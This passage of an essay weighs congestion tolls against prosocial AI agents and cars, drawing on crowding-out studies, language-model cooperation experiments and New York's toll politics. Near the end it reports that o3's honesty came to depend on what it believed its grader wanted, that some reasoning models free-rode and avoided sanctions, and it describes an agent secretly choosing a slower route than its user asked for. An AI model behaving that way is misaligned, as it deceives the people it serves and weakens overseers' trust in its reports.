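Subsidies are less reliable when drivers differ in how strongly they respond to money, and they need funding. To move half of the traffic to Pigou's long road, the operator would have to pay each driver there the equivalent of half an hour, or 15 minutes averaged over all drivers. Jalota and colleagues cite a scheme that avoids the funding problem by passing tolls from the better of two routes to users of the worse one. On Pigou's roads, a toll worth 15 minutes would fund an equal payment to each driver on the long road. Counting both time and money, every driver would then bear the equivalent of 45 minutes, and the operator would need outside money only for its running costs.

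### What prosocial agents cost

Huang and colleagues made agents prosocial by adding an instruction to their prompts, which costs almost nothing. They leave deeper changes, such as retraining the model, to future work.

Testing such a change may cost more than making it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) optimized a small model, Qwen3-4B, toward a social objective in four games. With the better of two methods, welfare rose from 67% to 92% in a game about a shared resource, from 73% to almost 100% in a public goods game, and slightly in a Stag Hunt. But in a trust game, welfare fell from 93.5% to 60.1%, even though the model went from following the policy counted as cooperative 13% of the time to following it every time. A developer who tested only the first three games would have missed the drop.

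Owners may also refuse to make their agents prosocial. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that prosocial prompting and training can help when providers and users choose to use them.

The total delay already includes the time that an altruistic car's owner gives up, so that time isn't an additional loss to society. Like a toll, it is mostly a transfer, but it goes directly to other drivers, so there is no revenue to refund. The sacrifice is wasted only when it helps nobody, for example when selfish drivers fill the space that an altruistic car leaves and save no time.

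### Is the saving from internal motives real?

If toll revenue comes back to users, tolls and altruism can both reduce the average trip on Pigou's roads to 45 minutes. Altruism then saves only the cost of collecting the tolls, minus the cost of building and checking the agents. In New York, collection cost about $10.5 million a month, or $126 million a year. The rest of the revenue is not a saving, because a city that replaced the toll with altruistic cars would have to find that money elsewhere or cut the projects it funds.

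Developers have an advantage when many agents run on the same model, because they can spread the cost of training and testing over all of them. A toll system, by contrast, has to record and bill every trip. But the operator saves the cost of collection only by shutting the toll system down. If the operator needs to keep charging the remaining selfish agents, society pays for both the training and the toll system.

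The saving can be much larger where payments would be burned. If two selfish agents want the same slot for jobs worth 10 and 6, they keep 8 on average with a lottery and 4 with a computational auction. Two agents that care only about the total value have no reason to exaggerate what their jobs are worth, so they can give the slot to the more valuable job and keep the full 10 without any payment.

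## Whether payments weaken the motive to help

The calculations so far treat a driver's altruism as fixed, so a toll adds to it. But a payment or a fine may reduce people's willingness to help, which economists call *crowding-out*.

Suppose every driver on Pigou's two roads has an altruism level of 1/2, which removes 89% of the avoidable delay without a toll. The operator then adds a toll equal to a quarter of the harm each driver does. If the drivers stay equally altruistic, the figure rises to 98%. But if paying the toll makes them entirely selfish, they count only a quarter of the harm, and the figure falls to 64%. If the operator then cancels the toll and the altruism doesn't return, everybody takes the short road and the saving disappears.

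A full marginal-cost toll would have produced the best split even if drivers were selfish. Crowding-out is therefore most harmful when charges are small or temporary, and it can be a reason to charge more. In the driving example, a toll equal to half the harm would be right if the drivers' altruism survived. If the toll eliminated that altruism, it would only make up for the loss, and the planner would have to double it. Bowles and Hwang (2007), in *Social Preferences and Public Economics*, study how a planner should set incentives that can strengthen or weaken people's motives.

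### Why a payment might backfire

A price can suggest that an act is for sale, so people feel free to buy as much of it as they like. Paying for a good deed can reduce the credit a person gets for it, because onlookers can't tell whether they did it for the money. Incentives can also convey distrust. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, adds that incentives may weaken people's sense that they are acting by choice, and that living under them may gradually teach people to be more selfish.

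Distrust can make people less generous even when no money changes hands. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld in which people behaved much less generously once the person in charge had ruled out their most selfish options. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) describe a related finding by Mulder and colleagues that sanctions could significantly reduce cooperation in groups that began with a lot of trust. One explanation is that a sanction makes people suspect that others wouldn't cooperate without it.

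### Generosity as a signal

The second of these mechanisms, the loss of credit, is the subject of a formal model by Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*. People differ in how generous they are, v, and in how much they value money, w. Others can see how much somebody helps, a, and the payment per unit of help, p, but not v or w. Each person chooses a to maximize

(v + w · p) · a − C(a) + μ · E[v | a, p] − ν · E[w | a, p]

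The first term is what the person gets from helping and being paid, and C(a) is the cost of the effort. E[v | a, p] is how generous the person appears to others, given the help and the payment, and E[w | a, p] is how greedy they appear. The weights μ and ν measure how much the person cares about each impression.

Without a payment, helping a lot is a clear sign of generosity. With one, it could equally be a sign of greed, so it does less for a person's reputation. For a simple case, let the cost be a²/2, let v and w vary independently and equally widely along normal curves, and set ν to zero. The average amount of help is then

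average v + p · average w + μ/(1 + p²)

The last term is the effort people make for the sake of their image. It shrinks as the payment rises because generosity accounts for only 1/(1 + p²) of the differences others observe. In the table, v and w both average 1, and μ = 4.

| Payment p | Help from generosity and money | Help for the sake of image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
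| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

Small payments reduce help, and only a payment above about 3.7 produces more help than no payment. If people didn't care about their image, every payment would increase help. Payments may still weaken the motive to help when people act in private, though, because in Bénabou and Tirole's theory people also care about how they see themselves.

The same reasoning applies to fines, since a person who behaves well under threat of a fine may just want to avoid paying it. An experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini fits the pattern in the table. They paid all participants a flat fee of 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who were also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

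### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known field study, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), recorded how often parents arrived late at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. From week 5, six randomly chosen centers charged 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for each child collected at least ten minutes late. These centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without explanation. The table gives average late arrivals per center per week, calculated from the published counts.

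| Weeks | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals more than doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favor they shouldn't abuse, but that the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy, and they kept seeing it that way once the fine was gone.

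Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that involves no loss of goodwill. The original contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, so a selfish parent might have feared a serious penalty, such as the center expelling the child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and parents still knew this after it ended. They conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation.

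Their follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), followed individual families for 18 weeks. Late arrivals again rose at the centers with a fine, and this time rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. If the fine had mainly destroyed a strong sense of duty, we might expect the most punctual families to change most. But habitual latecomers may have had the most to gain from arriving late.

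*The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst, 2004) models a society of altruists and egoists who all want social approval. In this model, a financial incentive can reduce contributions, and withdrawing it can reduce them further.

A fine that increases lateness can still succeed if it covers the harm the lateness causes. A congestion toll is meant to work as a price, so that drivers who really need the short road can pay to use it. Babysitters in Haifa earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine would have paid for about half an hour of babysitting. But the center's owner kept the money, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing.

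### Fines that worked

Unlike in Haifa, late pickups fell after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents in January 2013. According to Deschamps and Pénin, late pickups at its 32 after-school centers fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40%. They attribute the success to three features missing in Haifa. The town consulted parents first, justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and tied the amount to the length of the delay and the parents' income. It could also exclude a child in extreme cases, so parents could not assume that a fine was the worst penalty.

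All the centers introduced the fine at the same time, so there was no control group, and something else may have contributed to the fall in lateness. The result is still hard to square with the idea that fines generally destroy goodwill. Deschamps and Pénin suggest that parents are punctual partly because they expect others to be, in which case a fine can protect that norm by stopping a few late parents from undermining it.

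An attempt in 2020 to reproduce the Haifa result with online surveys also failed. Respondents who read a version of the day-care story said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once the fine in the story ended. Their answers showed little sign that the fine displaced their social motives. However, people who imagine a fine may not behave like parents who have paid one for three months.

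### Compensation for a nuclear waste site

Payments for accepting a burden can backfire too. In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published surveys asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that 50.8% of 305 residents were willing to accept the site, but only 24.6% were when the question included compensation. In a second survey of 206 residents, the share fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The amount offered made no difference.

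Residents may have lost the sense that they were doing their civic duty, or they may have taken the offer as a warning that the site was dangerous. In a randomized experiment on new power lines in Germany, offers of personal compensation reduced acceptance, while offers to the community had no effect. Either explanation could account for that reduction too. A payment to drivers who take Pigou's long road is less likely to alarm them, because they already know how long the trip takes.

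In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed fifty experiments and found that incentives often affect motives. Incentives weakened the motive to help (*crowding-out*) more often than they strengthened it (*crowding-in*). They also show that well-designed fines and subsidies can minimize crowding-out or even reverse it. This is evidence that crowding-out is real, but not that it usually outweighs the direct effect of the money, which can increase the rewarded behavior even when the motive weakens.

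### Moral appeals against prices

A field experiment on household electricity shows how much people's motives can achieve without a price increase when a request is repeated. Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018), in *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, randomly divided 691 households near Kyoto, Japan, into three groups. On very hot or cold weekdays, one group received a message asking them to use less electricity during three peak hours. A second group paid 65, 85 or 105 cents per kilowatt-hour in those hours instead of the usual 25. The control group received no message and paid the usual price. The experiment covered 15 days in the summer of 2012 and 21 days the following winter.

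| Reduction in peak-hour use, compared with the control group | Moral appeal | Higher price |
|---|---|---|
| First three summer days | 8% | 17% |
| Last three summer days | About zero | 12% |
| Average over the summer | 3% | 15% |
| First three winter days | 8% | 17% |
| Average over the winter | 3% | 16% |
| Three months after the winter treatment | None | 9% |

The appeal worked at first but had almost no effect by the third set of three days. After a break of about three months, it worked as well as it had at the start, then faded again. The effect of the price lasted much longer. Households in the price group also used less electricity in the hours just before and after the peak, and kept using less after prices returned to normal. They didn't buy more efficient appliances than the households that received appeals, but they more often reported using their existing appliances efficiently,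 which suggests the price had changed their habits.

In Haifa, the lateness that developed under the charge also continued after the charge ended. So we can't assume that removing a charge will restore people's earlier behavior.

No household in Kyoto received the appeal first and the price later, so Ito and colleagues didn't directly test whether prices displace goodwill. If prices did displace it, the loss was small compared with the effect of the price. The messages announcing high prices to the second group also asked people to reduce their use. The households had volunteered from more than 40,000 invited, so they may have been unusually responsive to both prices and requests.

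Road congestion resembles peak electricity use more than it resembles late pickup at day care, because each user adds a little to a shared load and few others notice. Few drivers choose a slower road as a favor to strangers, so a toll probably reduces goodwill less than a fine for keeping a teacher waiting. But a driver who regularly gives way to help others may feel differently about doing so once everybody pays for the space.

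### Do fines make language models less cooperative?

Most existing evidence on artificial agents suggests that payments don't weaken the motive to help. In Huang and colleagues' fishery, agents tried to exceed a catch limit less often when they read that it would be enforced, and selfish models in *CoopEval* cooperated far more when a contract made defectors pay. But the *CoopEval* models were instructed to maximize their own points, so they had little goodwill for the contract to weaken.

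A better test uses agents that already care about the group. In Huang and colleagues' games with hidden effort, agents told to be prosocial reached the best total almost every time, with or without an enforced contract. The contracts could fine open defection but not slacking, so an agent that assumed anything not fined was allowed would have scored much lower. The prosocial agents almost never behaved that way. However, a direct instruction to maximize the group's total may be harder to weaken than a motive that comes from training.

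Unprompted agents, which were given no instruction about their motives, show one pattern that resembles crowding-out. In the Stag Hunt with hidden effort, they did 12 points worse with an enforced contract than with an unenforced promise, while selfish agents did better with the contract. We would expect this if enforcement replaced goodwill with calculation. But the difference may only show that models follow instructions, since the prompt for a promise told them to honor it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap was just 1.4 points. Unprompted agents also did far better with either kind of agreement than with none.

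Models may also avoid sanctions if given the choice. In a set of public goods games from 2025, agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. Conventional language models overwhelmingly joined the group with sanctions, and free-riding fell. Most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, chose the group without sanctions. They free-rode more and earned less, both individually and as a group. Because the models chose their own groups, the results don't show how the same model would have behaved with and without sanctions. Still, they suggest that a voluntary system of fines may miss the agents most likely to free-ride.

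### Imitation or a displaced motive

If a fine did make a language model less cooperative, the cause could be quite different from the one in people. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about fines and favors and many accounts of the Haifa study. A model might become less helpful after reading about a fine because people in such stories do, while its concern for others, if it has any, stays the same.

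A toll is unlikely to weaken the motive to help in a routing program with an explicit altruism level α, because it adds a term to the car's costs without changing α. The only motivational risk is that the car counts the same harm twice, once through α and once through the toll.

A simple game can test whether a less transparent agent's concern for others has stayed constant. Suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3. An agent that adds λ times the total payoff to its own cooperates if λ is at least 1/2. If the operator then fines defectors 1/2 and returns the fines to the group, so that the total doesn't change, this threshold should fall to 1/4. An agent that reliably cooperated before the fine and reliably defects after it can't have had the same λ throughout. Either the fine reduced the agent's concern for others, or the agent was following some other rule, such as copying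 how people respond to fines.

Changing the wording can help to tell these explanations apart. An inspector could present the same deduction as a fine in a day-care story, as a fee in an unfamiliar setting, and as a number in a payoff table with no story. If cooperation falls only in the day-care story, imitation is the more likely explanation.

The inspector could then remove the fine. When a company runs a language model without further training, the model's weights stay fixed, so a fine can affect it only through the text it reads. The old behavior should return in a new conversation that doesn't mention the fine. Haifa's parents couldn't forget the fine this way, and an agent that keeps notes between tasks may not be able to either, if its notes record that it paid to use the crowded server and nobody objected.

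Fines could actually displace a motive during training, because training changes the model's weights. If developers deduct each fine from the reward that an agent trains on, the agent may learn to avoid fines rather than harm, and then do harm wherever it expects no fine. Something similar happened in Højmark and colleagues' experiment, where the honesty of OpenAI's o3 came to depend on what it believed its grader wanted. That experiment involved neither fines nor concern for other agents, so it shows only that training on rewards can make good conduct depend on those rewards. To test directly whether fines weaken the motive to help, a developer could train two copies of a prosocial model on the same tasks, one with fines and one without, and compare how carefully they work where no fine applies.

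## Public acceptance of road tolls and of agents that serve strangers

Both approaches depend on public acceptance, since voters can reject a toll and buyers can refuse an altruistic car. European cities have tested public acceptance of congestion charges for more than twenty years, and New York has for nearly two years. Most of the evidence on cars and software agents that put strangers ahead of their owners comes from surveys.

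### Votes before and after launch

Stockholm tried a road charge before asking voters about it. From January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday, and traffic across the ring fell by about a fifth. In a referendum that September, just over half of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, but most voters in the surrounding towns that held their own ballots opposed it. The charge became permanent in August 2007, and by 2011 roughly 70% of residents supported it.

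Mayor Ken Livingstone introduced London's £5 daily charge in February 2003 without a referendum and won re-election the next year. In the first year, traffic entering the zone fell by about 18% and delays by about 30%. By 2008 delays had returned to roughly their old level, which the city's transport agency blamed mostly on roadworks. The charge survived, but the next mayor removed a western extension about four years after it opened in 2007.

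Edinburgh and Greater Manchester voted on road tolls before drivers there had paid any. In 2005, 74% of Edinburgh's voters rejected a £2 daily charge. In 2008, 79% of voters in Greater Manchester rejected a rush-hour charge, even though approving it would have released nearly £3 billion for public transport.

This contrast suggests that a city should run a trial before holding a vote, but experience with a toll doesn't guarantee that a majority will support it. Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, began charging in January 2013, and 57% of its voters opposed the charge in an advisory referendum in September 2014. The city kept the charge, which was helping to pay for a rail tunnel. A city that ignores such a vote has a harder time claiming that drivers agreed to pay.

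### Why support tends to rise

Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) describes a "Valley of Political Death" that Daniel Firth charted, in which support for congestion charges falls just before launch and recovers afterward.

The most obvious explanation for public acceptance of road tolls is that people can see the benefits. In Stockholm, queues shrank within days, and people who had expected chaos saw that there was none. But visible benefits can't explain why London's charge survived after delays returned.

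Spending the revenue on something popular may help a scheme survive, as in Gothenburg, where cancelling the charge would have left the tunnel short of money. It is less effective at winning a first vote. Manchester's voters rejected a charge that came with a large and specific list of improvements, perhaps because they were surer of the charge than of the new trams.

Familiarity may matter more than either. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing*, compared surveys from before and after Gothenburg launched its toll. Support rose, which they attribute mainly to status quo bias, a preference for the existing arrangement. If they are right, growing support is weaker evidence of a toll's value than it seems, because people can also get used to a bad toll.

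The valley in public support also partly reflects which schemes get built. Edinburgh and Manchester never introduced their proposed tolls, so there is no "after" survey and we can't know whether residents would have come to accept them.

### New York's toll

New York's legislature ordered a toll for Manhattan's business district in April 2019. The toll would apply to federally funded roads, so the state also needed federal permission, which took more than five years to get. The process included an environmental review that ended in June 2023 and an agreement signed in November 2024, according to *Metropolitan Transportation Authority v. Duffy* (Liman, 2026), the federal court opinion that later upheld the toll.

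The greatest threat to the toll in 2024 came from Governor Kathy Hochul. She had campaigned for it but suddenly paused it that summer, as Trotter (2026) recounts in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*. A poll reported in *Congestion pricing* (Brachfeld, 2024) found that voters were nearly twice as likely to support the pause as to oppose it. Days after the November presidential election, Hochul revived the toll and cut the planned peak charge for cars from $15 to $9. The toll began on January 5, 2025.

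According to the MTA, 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, or about 73,000 fewer a day, and the distance driven inside it fell by 7.1%. The federal agreement's first-phase targets were reductions of 13.4% and 6.4%, so the toll appears to have missed the first target and met the second, if the baselines match. Weekday traffic inside the zone sped up by only 4%, but morning rush-hour traffic at the bridges and tunnels sped up by 23% on average. The MTA collects the toll as well as reporting these figures, but a traffic reduction this large would be hard to invent.

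The price has little to do with the marginal-cost formula. State law required the toll to raise enough net revenue to finance $15 billion of public transport projects, and the governor then cut the planned charge by 40% for political reasons. Neither step involved measuring the delay that one more car causes. A toll approved democratically can therefore still be too low or too high.

### Who can end the toll?

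On February 19, 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy withdrew federal approval of the toll. He argued that the federal program did not allow a toll that left many drivers without a free route, or one set mainly to raise money. President Trump had promised to end the toll, and the White House declared it dead the same day.

New York kept charging and sued. On March 3, 2026, Liman ruled that the secretary could not end the scheme unilaterally. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Federal Judge Rules Trump Can’t Kill Congestion Pricing* (2026), Liman wrote that "the democratic process worked" and found that the agreement let New York decide the toll's future.

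The federal government appealed in June. Its two main arguments are that the case is a contract dispute that belongs in a specialized court for claims against the government, and that an agency can reconsider an approval when circumstances or priorities change (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*).

The second argument became more awkward in November 2026, when the transportation department advertised $100 million in grants for reducing congestion and listed congestion pricing among the eligible projects. The department later removed those words from its website. *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon, 2026) reports that the MTA's lawyer told the appeals court about the announcement. The toll remains in force, but it is not yet legally secure because the case was still pending at the end of the month.

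In a separate case, two suburban counties lost an appeal on July 13, 2026. Orange County argued that the toll violated the constitutional right to travel, because driving is often the only practical way for its residents to reach Manhattan. Courthouse News' *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* (2026) reports that the judges found no precedent for treating a toll as a serious restriction on travel just because a route is important. Rockland County argued that the toll was a tax, which only a legislature can impose. The judges said that if it were a state tax, federal law would bar them from hearing the claim, so the argument belongs in state court.

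### Did New Yorkers come to like the toll?

A month before launch, 51% of the state's voters opposed the $9 plan and 29% supported it, according to Siena College's *Hochul Job Approval & Favorability Ratings Up a Little, Remain Negative* (2024). In May 2025, Siena College (2025) found an almost even split, but it had changed the question. The new version gave Hochul's case for the toll and Trump's case against it, then asked whether the toll should remain or be eliminated.

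People can oppose a toll and still not want it cancelled. In an early 2025 poll published by the Partnership for New York City, a business group, respondents gave very different answers about whether they opposed the toll and whether they wanted it cancelled.

| Statewide poll | Question | For the toll | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siena College, December 2024 | Support or oppose? | 29% | 51% |
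| Partnership for New York City, early 2025 | Support or oppose? | 27% | 47% |
| Same poll | Should Trump let it continue? | 59% | Not given |
| Siena College, March 2025 | Remain or be eliminated? | 33% | 40% |
| Same question, May 2025 | Remain or be eliminated? | 39% | 41% |
| Same question, June 2025 | Remain or be eliminated? | 37% | 44% |

Polls of city voters differ in the same way. In March 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that voters opposed the toll by 54% to 41%. That month, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Siena Poll* (2025), 42% wanted it to remain and 35% wanted Trump to end it. Reports of a dramatic turnaround compared this result with an earlier Siena poll, in which 56% of city voters opposed the toll, but the two polls asked different questions.

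Statewide opinion barely moved from March to June 2025, when the polls kept the same wording. Support for the toll trailed opposition by 7 points, then 2, then 7 again, all within the polls' margins of error. Partisanship may have limited any recovery, since the question named both politicians. In June, Democrats wanted to keep the toll by 51% to 30%, while three quarters of Republicans wanted to end it.

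In January 2026, WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later* described the political uproar as largely over. That fits the familiarity explanation, but people can stop protesting without changing their minds. New York therefore offers only weak evidence so far that drivers learn to like a toll, though it offers good evidence that a toll can survive unpopularity.

### Drivers who can least afford it

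Federal officials who objected to the toll repeatedly raised its effect on working-class drivers. A driver who pays $9 on 240 days a year spends $2,160, which is 5.4% of a $40,000 salary and 1.1% of a $200,000 one. The MTA reports that some drivers save as much as 15 minutes each way, or half an hour a day. For them, the toll is worth paying only if they value their time at more than $18 an hour, and most drivers save less than half an hour.

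In New York, drivers with household incomes of up to $50,000 pay half the toll after their first ten trips in a month. Twenty trips cost them $135 instead of $180, so a low-paid worker who drives in every day still pays most of the full price.

Many poorer New Yorkers don't drive into the zone. ABC7 New York's *New York City's congestion pricing one year later* cites the MTA's estimate that only about 140,000 people commute there by vehicle, while the subway carries nearly 3.9 million riders on an average day. Spending the revenue on public transport therefore moves money from a small group of drivers to a much larger and generally poorer group of passengers. Equal cash refunds would have left more drivers better off, but would not have paid for elevators or signals.

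A toll can also push traffic into poorer neighborhoods outside the zone. The project's sponsors promised $125 million for measures to offset such harms, including cleaner trucks and new refrigeration units at a Bronx food market. According to the MTA, truck traffic on the Cross Bronx Expressway fell by 4.3% in the first year, so the feared diversion hasn't appeared there.

Suburban commuters with a modest wage, a fixed shift and no good train still have a legitimate complaint, because average gains for passengers don't compensate them. A larger discount would, and the law Congress passed for such tolls already lets operators spend revenue on low-income drivers.

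### Cars that people praise and won't buy

An altruistic car can look less coercive than a toll because it requires no bills or cameras and leaves no government record of who drove where. But it may lengthen its owner's trips without the owner knowing.

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys in the United States about a more extreme sacrifice. In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants liked the idea of others buying such cars but were less keen to ride in one themselves.

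Participants were less willing to buy a driverless car if the government required such cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 21 with the requirement and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule could increase deaths overall by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) later collected about 40 million decisions on crash dilemmas from people around the world. Participants strongly preferred to save more lives, though other preferences varied between countries. Participants weren't asked which car they would buy, so the results support only the first half of the earlier finding, that people favor saving more lives.

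Both studies are indirect evidence about traffic. A crash dilemma is rare and involves death, while a considerate routing program might delay its owner by three minutes. People may find that delay much easier to accept, but they would face it often and could easily compare their trip with a neighbor's. A more direct survey would describe two cars, state the average minutes lost and saved, and ask people to choose one and pay for it.

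If status quo bias keeps a toll in place, it might also keep owners from changing a car's cooperative default setting. A manufacturer could then get many cars to cooperate without persuading anybody that cooperation is right. This would help traffic, but leaving a default unchanged is a weak form of consent.

### May an agent spend its user's time?

Developers of general-purpose AI agents have started to publish rules on whom their agents serve. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI (2026) organizes its rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It treats faithfulness as the foundation, and a person's instructions as usually the clearest evidence of what that person wants.

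Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes between the people Claude acts for and the others it deals with. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also forbids Claude from giving someone a worse result while pretending otherwise.

These rules protect strangers from deception and serious harm, but they don't require an agent to value a stranger's time as much as its user's. If a user asks for the fastest route, an agent that secretly picks a slower one to relieve traffic is being disloyal and dishonest. It could instead tell the user that leaving ten minutes later would spare other people an hour of delay, and let the user decide. A company could also advertise a setting that takes other people into account and leave it on by default.

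A car with an altruism level of 1/4 accepts a one-minute detour only if the detour saves others at least four minutes in total. Owners might care more about the most time they could lose, so a manufacturer could also cap that loss.

A cap has a price, which we can calculate on Pigou's two roads. Suppose every car is fully altruistic but refuses to lose more than c hours on any trip. When the short road carries a share x of the traffic, a car that takes the one-hour road instead loses 1 − x hours. Cars therefore stop leaving the short road once x has fallen to 1 − c. For caps of up to half an hour, the share of the avoidable delay removed is

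4c · (1 − c)

| Most that a car may lose on one trip | Avoidable delay removed | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 31% | 55.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 56% | 51.7 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 45 minutes |

With a ten-minute cap on the time each car gives up for others, no trip takes longer than the hour that everybody would spend if all cars were selfish, and the average trip is more than eight minutes shorter. An owner could still save time by switching to a selfish car, but at most ten minutes a trip. Owners would probably accept a limited, visible sacrifice more readily than an open-ended one.

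### Consent and appeal

New York's drivers had several ways to influence the $9 toll, though they didn't each agree to pay it. Their legislature passed the law, they could comment during the environmental review, and they could vote against a governor who supported the toll. The federal agreement also requires annual audits, 60 days' notice of changes to the toll structure, and reports on the results for at least ten years. The counties that objected argued their case in court and lost.

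A company that changes the routing software in a million cars currently needs much less permission than a government that introduces a toll. Google tested rerouting in ten US cities without a vote. Car owners can switch to another product more easily than voters can replace a governor, but only if the owners know what the software is doing. People who live on a quiet street that suddenly fills with rerouted cars don't have that option, because they are not the company's customers.

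These differences depend on who decides as well as on the method. A cloud company can introduce a congestion charge overnight without asking anyone, while a legislature could publicly debate a minimum altruism level for cars. If it adopted one, agents that serve strangers would have the same democratic backing as New York's toll, although Bonnefon and colleagues' results suggest that some buyers would delay their purchase or keep their old cars.

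Appeals are harder to arrange for prosocial cars than for tolls. A driver who is billed wrongly can show a receipt and get a refund, but a passenger who arrives late has no record of the faster route the car could have taken and can't get the time back. A car could keep a private log of the routes it rejected, the minutes its owner lost and its estimate of what others saved. Owners could use the log to challenge detours that helped nobody, and regulators could use it to check whether the same neighborhoods always receive the diverted traffic.
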